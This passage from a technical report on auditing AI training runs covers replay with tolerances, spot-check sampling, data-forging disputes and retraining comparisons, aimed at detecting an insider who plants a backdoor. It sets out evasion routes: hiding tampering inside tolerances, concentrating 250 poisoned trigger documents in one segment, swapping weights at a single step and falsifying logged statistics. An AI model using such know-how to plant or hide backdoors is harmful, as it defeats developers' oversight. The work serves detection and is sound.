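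Some of the cat-and-dog network's operations do not repeat exactly, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. At 0.84, the recorded end could be wrong by 84% of the segment's movement and still pass. In one false run, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. Only 35 of its 50 steps were real, which gave a ratio of 0.58, but the segment passed because the tolerance was 0.65.

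Much of this looseness came from multiplying the largest error in the verifier's own segments, 0.084, by ten to get a tolerance of 0.84. Even with that tolerance, about 3% of the honest cat-and-dog runs failed the replay test, and a smaller multiplier would have rejected at least as many. Measuring the noise on several runs instead of one should help more than shrinking the multiplier.

Replaying the ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds. The whole verification still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier first trained its own model from start to finish. Most second teams checking a frontier run could not do a full training run of their own. They could instead replay the same segment several times on different machines and measure how much the results vary. This takes much less computation, but the machines should include the type that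 the original team used, or the measurement may miss differences between chips.

The tests did not include adversaries who adapted to the check. The procedure does not require each segment's recorded end to match the next segment's recorded start, or the last segment's recorded end to match the delivered model. The original team could therefore log one run and deliver a model from another. Comparing the sealed hashes would detect this.

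### Tests on language models

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested replay with a tolerance on much larger models. Their system, AFTune, is for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. The adversary is the company, which might cheat and is closer to an insider than a model thief is. The replay runs on the company's computers inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the computer's operator from tampering with the calculation.

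The protected area has too little memory to hold a large language model, so AFTune divides the training into blocks that each cover a few layers over a few steps. The company records the weights and optimizer memory at the start and end of each block. For every step, it also records the values that pass between neighbouring groups of layers, both when the model makes its predictions and when the program computes the gradient. The protected processor can then recompute, for example, four layers over eight steps without loading the rest of the model.

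Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Recording slowed training by 11–28% for Qwen and 18–36% for Llama. For Qwen, the records took up 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks needed less time and storage but had larger replay errors, because differences built up over more steps and layers.

They judge the errors small enough for checking training, even with 16-bit numbers. But they measure each error relative to the weights, which may barely change in a few steps of fine-tuning. Dividing by how much the weights changed would be a harder test. Their results for checking the model's answers also call for caution, because 16-bit errors were too large there for a meaningful guarantee. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

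AFTune still needs determinism if the company wants to save fewer checkpoints, because the missing states then have to be recomputed and must match the sealed hashes exactly. An internal second team can see the weights and use full-sized machines, so it can replay whole segments without storing the values that pass between layers.

Replaying a segment may not need a tolerance. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using deterministic software and 16-bit numbers. They trained only a small set of added weights, which is easier than training a whole model. Still, a second team that can reproduce the steps exactly does not need to choose δ. A tolerance is more useful when the original team did not prepare for exact replay or when the second team has different hardware.

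When a replay exceeds the tolerance, the second team has to look for innocent causes before it suspects tampering. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which compares two independently written programs that fine-tuned the same model, gives a useful order for these checks. The researchers first checked that both programs computed the same loss from the same weights before any training. They then compared the loaded weights one by one, then the exact tokens each program produced from the same record, and finally the losses on held-out text at 42 points during training. A fault at an early stage can explain a difference at a later one.

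Chang, Kuo and colleagues had no calibrated tolerance when they rebuilt a released 150-million-parameter language model. They wanted to base the tolerance on two evaluations of the same checkpoint, but the model's developer, Ai2, had evaluated each checkpoint only once, so they instead used 1% for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The rebuilt model's perplexity differed from the original's by up to 4.7% at step 10,000 and up to 2.0% at the end. To find out why, they had to train another copy for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings.

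## How much tampering could fit inside the tolerance

A tolerance wide enough to allow rounding noise also allows a deliberate change of the same size. The change may be tiny in any one segment, but an insider can use the full tolerance again in the next, because the second team starts every replay from the recorded checkpoint, which already includes any earlier changes.

### How small deviations add up

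Let Wᵢ be the recorded weights at the end of segment *i*, and let R(Wᵢ₋₁) be the weights that an exact run of the declared steps would produce from the recorded start. Then

Wᵢ = R(Wᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the deviation. Ignoring noise in the replay itself, the segment passes if eᵢ is no longer than δ. The check limits each deviation but not their total. Xia and colleagues point out that the steps after an altered one can still replay correctly, because each begins from the altered state. A large change therefore fails only in the segment where it happened, and a series of changes that each stay within δ fails nowhere.

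As a simplification, suppose that each segment of an M-segment run adds a deviation of size δ, which survives unchanged to the end. In a space with billions of dimensions, independent deviations are almost at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of their lengths add, so the total is about √M·δ. Deviations that all point in the same direction add up to M·δ. With 10,000 segments, the total is about 100δ for independent deviations and 10,000δ for deviations in the same direction.

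Real training changes the deviations it inherits. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 segments if each segment multiplied the existing deviation by a fixed factor:

| Effect of each segment on the existing deviation | Independent errors | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 1% | 7δ | 100δ |
| Leaves it unchanged | 100δ | 10,000δ |
| Enlarges it by 0.01% | 180δ | 17,200δ |

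No single factor describes a real run. The reruns by Chang, Kuo and colleagues drifted apart much faster at first than later, and the effect of a training example fades as the model trains on other data. The direction of a deviation probably matters too. Later gradients will tend to undo a deviation that makes the model worse at predicting the training text, but later training may do little to remove one that affects only the response to a trigger that never appears in that text.

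Scaling the tolerance to the size of each update does not stop tampering from accumulating. If the tolerance is 10% of the distance the weights move in each segment, an insider can still add a tenth of a segment's movement to each one. Over 10,000 equal segments, this adds up to the movement of 1,000 whole segments.

### Honest noise leaves room for a push

One might expect honest noise to use up most of a tight tolerance. It uses up surprisingly little, again because of the right angles. If the noise in a segment has length ε and an insider adds a push of length *p* in an unrelated direction, the total error is √(ε² + p²). The segment passes as long as

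p ≤ √(δ² − ε²)

If δ is only 10% above the noise, the push can be 46% as long as the noise. If δ is ten times the noise, the margin *SciCheck* adds, the push can be almost ten times as long as the noise.

### Is that enough to plant a behaviour?

The number of segments that need tampering depends on how far the weights must move to plant the behaviour. If the shortest such move has length B, and training neither shrinks nor enlarges the pushes, at least B/δ segments must contain a push, where δ is the tolerance per segment. As a hypothetical example, if B equalled the movement of 20 ordinary segments, a tolerance of 10% of each segment's movement would require pushes in at least 200 segments. At 84%, the loosest tolerance in the *SciCheck* experiments, the minimum would be 24.

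The replay experiments by Fang and colleagues measure noise and false training records, but not B, so they can't show whether a given tolerance is safe against a secret loyalty. A second team could estimate B for its own model by training a harmless test behaviour into a copy of a checkpoint and measuring how far the weights moved. This would give only an upper limit, since an insider might get the same behaviour with a smaller change. If B were thousands of times larger than δ, an insider would need most of a long run to accumulate the change. If B were only a few times larger, the tolerance would be useless against this threat.

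Distance is also a crude measure of behaviour. Chang, Kuo and colleagues' reruns ended almost as far apart as models with different seeds, even without tampering. A much smaller change could matter more if it affected the few weights that a particular response depends on. The ratio B/δ therefore has to come from tests of the behaviour in question, not from typical distances between models.

### Tests for a deliberate push

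Comparing the direction of the recorded and replayed updates, as well as their size, catches some false records that a fixed tolerance accepts. Fang and colleagues' scaled threshold makes this comparison, and it stopped the attacks known at the time. The researchers also tested whether it would reject honest training merely for making small updates, and a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs. But the rule applies to one update at a time, so it would accept a long series of updates that all deviate slightly in the same direction.

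To find such a lean, the second team can subtract the replayed end weights from the recorded ones for each segment and add up the differences. Suppose it replays 100 segments, each with independent, ordinary noise of length 1. The total will have a length of about 10. Now suppose every segment also contains a push of about 0.46 in the same direction. Each segment still passes a tolerance of 1.1, but the total grows to about 47. Pushes in unrelated directions would escape this test, but under the simplification above they would also add up only as slowly as noise.

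But honest errors may also lean in one direction. Nvidia's matrix units, for example, cut off digits instead of rounding, so two chips that do this at different points could differ systematically. The second team would first have to measure how quickly the total grows in runs it knows are honest, on the same types of chip. The replay tests of Jia and colleagues, Fang and colleagues and *SciCheck* all check each segment separately, so their results don't show how well a test of the total would work.

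A related option is to replay several consecutive segments without returning to the recorded checkpoints in between. Tampering that pushes in one direction then builds up in the comparison instead of being reset at each checkpoint. Differences that arise without tampering also build up, and they can grow quickly, so this is likely to help only over fairly short stretches.

Replaying on several types of hardware helps the second team measure the noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin did this with two Nvidia chips, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, repeated each step ten times and recorded the largest distance between the weights. With ordinary settings, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on the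 other type. Deterministic settings reduced it to zero on the same type of chip but raised it to 10⁻⁶ between the two types. A second team that owned only the RTX 4090 and set its tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest run from a V100.

Averaging many replays removes most of the noise on the second team's side, but the record still contains the noise of the original run. If both sides are equally noisy, averaging reduces the error expected without tampering by at most 29%.

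A separate tolerance for each step would stop an insider from exploiting the noisiest part's limit during quieter parts of the run, but nobody has a general way to calculate it. Measurements can at least show which settings need their own threshold. In Suliman and colleagues' tests, batch size changed the error by at most a factor of about ten, while the number format mattered much more. For the digit network, the largest error rose from about 10⁻⁸ with 32-bit numbers to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ with bfloat16.

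Exact replay makes all of these tests unnecessary, because δ is zero and nothing can accumulate. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason, although deterministic kernels slowed their training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

### The data-forging dispute

Someone could also change the list of data and keep the real weights, the reverse of what the insider has done so far. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raised this possibility in a debate about privacy. When people withdraw permission to use their data, a company may have to remove the data's influence from its model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Thudi and colleagues argued that the company could leave the model as it was and produce a training log that omits the withdrawn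 data.

A training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average, so a log that names the wrong batch may still lead from one recorded checkpoint to the next within the tolerance. The researchers call this substitution forging. They prove that, for two datasets drawn from the same source, the chance of finding a close enough substitute batch approaches 100% as batch size grows without limit. Unlike the thief that proof-of-learning was designed to stop, the company that trained the model, or an insider, has the whole log and needs to falsify only the entries for the disputed data.

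Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, 2023) applied the idea to tests that guess whether a particular item was in a model's training data. They reported that a model's owner could produce a valid-looking log without the item for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method did not work for outliers, items unlike the rest of the data.

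How serious this is depends on the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a 2023 objection by Baluta and colleagues that a replay with the original seeds, software and hardware should have no error, so any error is a sign of foul play. Baluta and colleagues also proved that the existing forging methods could not produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is achievable under those conditions, but consider it unrealistic to demand when the original hardware is unavailable. They say the earlier forging papers left out a basic comparison between the errors in forged records and those in honest replays.

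They made that comparison with four small networks of 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. One worked on tables of personal data, two on images and one on film reviews. They used the published forging methods and compared the results with the largest error in any honest replay:

| Number format | Share of the batch replaced | Size of forged error compared with honest error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or float16 | All | At least 10,000 times as large |
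| bfloat16 | All | About 100 times as large |
| 32-bit (digit network) | One item in 2,000 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| bfloat16 | One item in 100 | At the closest, about the same size to 10 times as large |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has measured the honest noise carefully can detect the existing attacks. The conclusion is convincing for tampering with entire batches. For single items in bfloat16, the gap between honest noise and the effect of tampering nearly closes at some points in training, and a tolerance of ten times the measured noise would cover much of the remaining gap. Large language models are usually trained under these conditions, in low precision and with large batches. In a typical OPEN-1B step, for example, one of the 1,152 text windows would have had little effect on the average. However, the bfloat16 results come from the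 image and table networks, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a language model.

The study also examined whether two different batches could ever give exactly the same gradient. For simple, fully connected networks, it proves that this is impossible if each batch contains a single labelled item. Larger batches can have exact substitutes, possibly infinitely many. For networks with several layers, the proof of this covers cases in which the first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the batch. But the substitutes can contain impossible data, such as pixels with fractional or negative brightness. The researchers found no efficient way to restrict the search to valid images, and conjecture that none may exist. They also tried every possible batch in some miniature problems with four-pixel images, the largest of which had about 7.6 million candidates, and found no match.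 Text consists of whole tokens, so exact forging should face a similar obstacle there, but the study did not test this.

Forging looks less useful for hiding a planted behaviour than for hiding ordinary data. Suliman and colleagues found that items with a high loss were the hardest to replace, because they have large gradients. Documents that teach a model a new behaviour will usually start with a high loss. They may also be outliers, for which Kong and colleagues' method failed. As the model learns the documents, their loss falls, but so does their further effect on the weights.

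The second team can also prevent an insider from choosing which batch to log as a substitute. Published forging methods search many candidate batches for a close match. If the sealed dataset and an independently supplied seed determine the data order, only one batch is acceptable at each step, and the second team can reject a log that lists any other before starting the replay. An insider could still train on something else, but its effect on the weights would have to stay within δ of that batch's effect.

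### "These inputs suffice" and "these inputs were used"

A successful replay shows that the declared inputs are enough to get from one recorded checkpoint to the next, but not that the original team used them. Thudi and colleagues call this result plausibility, and conclude that claims about which data a model has learned from require an audit of the training process itself.

The difference is essential to someone whose private records or copyrighted text went into the model, because their complaint is that the data was used. Evidence of that use has to be collected during the training run. Liu and Sharma's signing program, which fingerprints each batch on the training machine, is one attempt to provide it.

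If re-execution matches the original run exactly at every step from verified starting weights, the declared inputs are sufficient to produce the delivered model. That is enough for someone looking for a secret loyalty, because undeclared data can't have added anything to the model. With a tolerance, the declared inputs explain each segment only to within δ, and the unexplained differences may add up to a behaviour that none of those inputs would have taught.

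## Choosing which steps to replay, and how many

A spot check can catch a false step only if the second team replays that step. The chance of replaying at least one false step depends on how much of the run the team replays and how many steps the insider altered.

### The chance of drawing an altered step

Suppose a run has N steps and *k* of them are invalid, meaning that the recorded result does not follow from the recorded start and the declared inputs. Once the record is sealed, the second team draws *s* different steps at random. Write C(N, s) for the number of ways to choose *s* steps from N. Of these possible draws, C(N − k, s) contain only valid steps. Every draw is equally likely, so the chance of drawing at least one invalid step is

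P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Xia and colleagues calculate the chance that ten steps drawn from 200 include at least one invalid step. It is 5.00% if one step is invalid, 22.83% if five are, and 40.85% if ten are. If only one step is invalid, the second team would need to draw 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of including it.

In a long run, the formula is very close to 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where *f* is the share of steps drawn. The length of the run then no longer matters:

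| Invalid steps | 1% of steps drawn | 5% drawn | 10% drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second team checks more steps than it draws, because each replay has to start from the last checkpoint before the drawn step. In one example by Xia and colleagues, with five altered steps and a checkpoint every five steps, the extra steps raise the chance of covering an altered step from 22.83% to 55%.

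### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives a reference point for how many steps an insider would need to alter. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

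The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the larger models trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Suppose an insider adds 250 such documents without declaring them, each in a different step. A second team that replays a random 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of including at least one affected step. Exact replay would then expose the addition, though a replay with a tolerance might not.

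Since the number of documents hardly depends on model size, the second team has to replay a fixed share of the run, not a fixed number of steps. Replaying 800 steps gives a 92% chance of including at least one of the documents in a run of 80,000 steps, but only a 22% chance in a run of 800,000.

### Putting the poison in fewer places

The 92% figure assumes that the documents are spread over the whole run. Souly and colleagues considered an attacker who plants documents on the web and can't choose when the model trains on them, but an insider can put them all in a few batches.

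The researchers tested some of this on a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned batches contained 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned documents, and the attack needed more poisoned documents in total at higher percentages. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned documents each update contains, but they leave this for further study. If they are right, an insider can't fit the whole attack into one ordinary training step.

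That helps little if the second team draws whole segments. OPEN-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into about 810 segments. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, they land in about 215 different segments, and replaying eight segments still gives a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. If the insider puts all 250 in one segment, the chance drops to 1%. The batches in that segment would not be dense, because each step would contain only two or three poisoned documents among 1,152 text windows. The German backdoor took at most a few hundred steps to plant. Shorter segments would force the insider to spread the documents over more of them, but would require more checkpoints.

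An insider who writes the record could also train the backdoor into a private copy of the model and substitute the altered weights at a single step. Then *k* is 1, and a 1% sample of steps has a 1% chance of catching the substitution.

The second team can look for unusually large jumps between neighbouring checkpoints without replaying any training. To avoid such a jump, the insider would have to spread the change over more segments, which makes random sampling more likely to catch it. But Choi and colleagues note that small changes to the weights can be enough to plant a backdoor, so there may be no large jump to find.

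### Detection and deterrence

Sampling works well for detecting manipulation that affects many segments, such as large amounts of undeclared data or long stretches of skipped training. If an insider needs to manipulate only one segment, a small sample will probably miss it and is mainly useful as a deterrent.

Xia and colleagues describe deterrence with a simple model. Let G be what the insider gains if nobody notices, and L what they lose if caught. If the check catches them with probability P, cheating has a negative expected payoff when

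L / G > (1 − P) / P

With ten draws from 200 steps, the loss must be more than 19 times the gain if one step is invalid, 3.38 times if five are, and 1.45 times if ten are. If the chance of detection is 1%, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a "covert adversary", who breaks the rules only if they can still appear to comply. He proposes that governments check AI developers by inspecting a random sample of their chips, and compares this with the United States' random inspections of Russian missiles under the START treaties. A company or a state that has signed an agreement has a lot to lose from being caught, and so may an employee with a career to protect. But a foreign agent who can leave the country before the audit has much less to lose, and control over a widely used model could be worth a great deal to the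 state behind them, so a 1% chance of detection is unlikely to deter them.

### Segments to replay every time

A second team can close some of the gap by always replaying the places where tampering would be most useful or easiest to disguise.

The end of the run is the most important part to replay, because no later training can weaken a change that an insider makes there. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor gradually became less reliable. The second team should therefore replay the last segment of every run, including the final step and any conversion of the weights before delivery.

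The boundaries between stages need the same treatment. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the data, the settings and often the code all change at once. People expect the loss to jump there, which makes it a convenient place to substitute different weights. One group may also hand the checkpoint to another without either checking that the file is unchanged. The team re-executing the run can replay the last segment before the boundary and the first one after it, and confirm that the checkpoint's hash at the end of one stage matches its hash at the start of the next.

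An insider can also use restarts and manual changes to hide tampering. Checking these points may require replaying only a small part of the run. OPEN-1B had six restarts and two occasions when the program skipped updates. With the first and last segments, that makes about ten segments, or 1.2% of the run. A careful insider will expect these checks and tamper elsewhere, so the second team still needs to replay a random sample of the remaining segments.

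### Sampling guided by loss and update size

The second team could concentrate on steps that look unusual instead of drawing every step with equal probability. Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit to test this. It scores each step on two statistics that the provider reports, the change in loss from the previous step and the distance the weights moved. The score measures how far each statistic is from the run's median, relative to how much that statistic normally varies. The auditor takes about 80% of the sample from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. A high score only makes a step more likely to be drawn. Whether the step passes depends on the replay.

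In one full trial, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and falsified three of them. They reported a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to replay. The first seven passed, but the audit failed at step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate tests aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught those changes too.

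How much the scores helped depended on the type of tampering. In three 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. Three of those five steps scored in the top 15% in every run, which raised the chance that a sample of ten would include a tampered step from 22.83% to 64.02%. When the researchers skipped five updates instead, the top group contained none of the skipped steps in two runs and one in the third. With none in the top group, the chance fell to 5.15%, because the auditor drew eight of its ten samples from that group.

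The researchers then measured how this affected the time an audit takes. For a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they calculated how many draws each method needed for at least a 90% chance of hitting an altered step, and timed audits of that size:

| Tampering | Altered steps in the top 15% | Draws needed, random → guided | Median audit time, random → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 | 37 → 12 | 265 → 135 s (−49%) |
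| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 | 20 → 6 | 189 → 63 s (−67%) |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 | 37 → 46 | 265 → 365 s (+38%) |

These savings come from favourable conditions. The researchers calculated the number of draws from their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not have. They also timed every audit on the same honest run, so that early failures would not shorten some audits. Audit time did not fall in proportion to the number of draws, partly because the auditor replayed some steps more than once.

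The audits relied on exact replay, so the auditor needed the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. The researchers separately confirmed that replay was exact over 2,100 steps.

Guided sampling has a more basic weakness, which is that an insider who writes the logs can falsify them. Xia and colleagues replaced the statistics at the altered steps with smooth, ordinary-looking values. None of those steps then reached the top group, and guided sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for random sampling. A replay would expose a false value, but only if the auditor drew that step. An insider who poisoned only a few documents in a large batch might not even have to falsify the logs, because the documents would barely change the average loss or the update size.

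A second team should therefore draw as large a random sample as it would have drawn without the scores, and then add guided replays. That way, misleading statistics can waste the extra replays but can't reduce the chance of detection that random sampling provides. The distance between two saved checkpoints is a better guide than reported statistics, because the second team can measure it itself.

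### Testing every checkpoint for traces of its data

Choi and colleagues propose a test cheap enough to apply to every segment, which they call proof-of-training-data. It relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document *d* and weights W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The held-out text comes from the same dataset, but the model never trains on it. If the original team trained on *d* between two checkpoints, M should usually rise from the first to the second. The second team takes, say, 1% of the documents listed for each segment and calculates their loss at the checkpoints before and after that segment. This requires running the model but not training it. The researchers estimate that their new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, assuming that running the model on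 a document takes a third as much compute as training on it.

The same measurements can put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the original team left out. Suppose 10% of held-out documents show a change in M below some threshold. If the team had used none of the declared documents, about 10% of those should fall below it too. If only 2% do, the team left out at most about 20% of the declared documents, subject to sampling error.

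The researchers tested this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps) and on public models with up to one billion parameters. They joined the first part of one training run to the later part of another. Checkpoints after the join showed no memorization of the documents listed for the earlier segments, which exposed the false history. They also made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones. Their loss on held-out text looked normal, but they did not show the expected rise in memorization.

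The test is much less useful against added data, because the second team can't measure the memorization of documents it doesn't know about. It has to look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, and replay those. In the experiments, this movement was visible when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind. Two hundred and fifty documents would be a far smaller addition to most pretraining segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect small additions of data, backdoors planted with them, or small direct changes to the weights. An insider might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate.

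Memorization also appears weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and a planted behaviour would last best. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the training data does not exist before the run and so can't be used to fix the seed in advance. A second team looking for a secret loyalty can use the method to rule out an invented training history with little compute, but would still need replays.

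### Finding the first disagreement

If two parties have both run the whole training and their final hashes differ, they can search for the step where their results first disagreed instead of sampling steps.

The simplest search is bisection. Both parties start from the same weights but end with different ones. They compare hashes at the midpoint. If the hashes match, a disagreement must arise in the second half, and otherwise one must arise in the first half. They repeat this on the half they identified until one step remains. For the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B, that takes at most 17 comparisons.

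Arun and colleagues use a variation in their system, Verde, because hashing a large model at every step can be slow. Each party saves, for example, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints during training and sends their hashes to a referee, who finds the first interval in which they disagree. Both parties rerun that interval, saving 20 checkpoints within it, and repeat the process until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. The reruns cover 1/20 of the training, then 1/400, then 1/8,000 and so on, for a total of less than 6%. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the total is less than 1.1%, but storage for an 8-billion-parameter model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

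The referee then looks inside the disputed step. A training step consists of many separate operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a known order. Each party sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ. If the parties disagree about the inputs or which operation to perform, the referee can settle it from the earlier hashes and the agreed model design. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, so a regulator or a company's board could have someone settle the dispute without a large cluster.

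The method works only if at least one party is honest and honest parties always get identical results. Like any replay, it misses tampering in software that both parties share. It also requires at least twice the computation of the original run, since both parties must complete the training.

A second team that has already repeated a whole run exactly can use bisection to explain a mismatch with little extra computation. Bisection can trace the difference between the two final models to one operation in one step, which makes it much easier to tell a hardware fault from an undeclared document. But it finds only one point of disagreement. To look for further tampering, the second team has to continue from the original team's weights after that step, because its own run has followed a different path since then.

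### Dividing the run among many auditors

Donaghy and colleagues argue that replaying a sample of steps is not enough, because a few documents can plant a backdoor. Their answer for OPEN-1B is to let many outsiders replay individual steps until together they have covered the whole run.

Independent random samples cover many steps quickly at first, but they are an inefficient way to reach the last few. If 100 auditors each replay their own random 1% of the steps, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them checks a particular step. But if volunteers picked steps of OPEN-1B at random, they would need about 960,000 replays on average to check every step, or almost 12 replays per step. If a coordinator assigned the steps, 80,957 replays would be enough.

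If only one auditor checks a step, that auditor might be careless or might be working with the insider. It is safer to assign every step to several auditors, chosen at random after the record is sealed. If 10% of the auditors are dishonest and three check each step, the chance that all three are dishonest is about one in 1,000. One honest auditor is enough, because anyone can repeat a replay that failed and check whether the hashes differ.

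Lazy auditors are harder to deal with because Donaghy and colleagues publish the hash of every step, so an auditor could copy a step's end hash and claim to have replayed the step. A coordinator could prevent this by keeping the end hashes secret until the auditors have submitted their own.

A company that can't show its data and weights to outsiders could divide the replay among internal groups over several months. Together, the groups would cover every step without any one of them repeating the whole run, but they would need to be independent of anyone who might have tampered with it.

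## Retraining from scratch and comparing the two models

A replay starts from a checkpoint that the original team saved. If no usable checkpoints exist, or the second team doesn't want to rely on them, the second team can train its own model from scratch with the declared data, code and settings. Unless the software reproduces the training run exactly, the two models' weights won't match, and the second team has to judge from other evidence whether both models were trained the same way.

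The second team loses little by choosing a new seed, because on ordinary software a rerun with the original seed differs from the first model almost as much as a run with a new seed does. Chang, Kuo and colleagues also pretrained models that shared only the starting weights, or only the data order, with an earlier run. After safety training, these pairs overlapped no more in which harmful requests they refused than pairs that shared neither. A new seed also protects against an insider who searched for a seed with a side effect useful to them.

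### Seed variance

Seed variance is the spread in results between models that share everything except the seed. Few developers measure it for pretraining because each measurement takes another full run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats with independent seeds are uncommon in comparisons of models with one to eight billion parameters. It used three seeds for most of its settings, at sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters, and one of the 1.3-billion-parameter runs diverged, which shows that an honest repeat can fail altogether.

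Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The data order was the same every time, and only the random starting weights differed. The table gives the standard deviation between the ten models, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average:

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation (points) |
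|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 0.21 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 3,610 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 |

Later work on other models found a similar pattern. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that scores on many tests varied greatly, even with a fixed data order, though HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. The three-billion-parameter baseline models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), trained with three seeds, differed by 1.6 points on a grammar test.

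Average scores over many tests are steadier than scores on a single test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. The averages over ten tests were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7, while the scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

Post-training adds further variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a score for harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning seeds was about twice the ±3.4-point error expected from using only 1,000 test questions.

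Measurements of run-to-run noise in reinforcement learning differ widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about five points between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its runs with three seeds and found variation of at most about 0.5 points on a coding test for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with seven billion. In *PRIOR* (2026), the starting model made a large difference. The standard deviation was 0.19 points across three runs from one version of a seven-billion-parameter model and 1.08 across three runs from another. On one test about charts, the second version's scores varied by 3.36 points. A second team therefore has to measure the noise for the recipe it is checking instead of taking a typical value from the literature.

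### Many models fit the same data

Seed variance matters more because models with equal scores often behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations. The equation *x* + *y* = 10, for instance, has many solutions. Similarly, the training data may not determine how a model behaves on unusual inputs, leaving it to an arbitrary choice such as the seed.

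To test this, the researchers took production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained copies of each that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, and that did equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, such as changing the kind of input, comparing results for different groups of people, or altering one detail of an input. In every application, the copies behaved differently from one another under stress.

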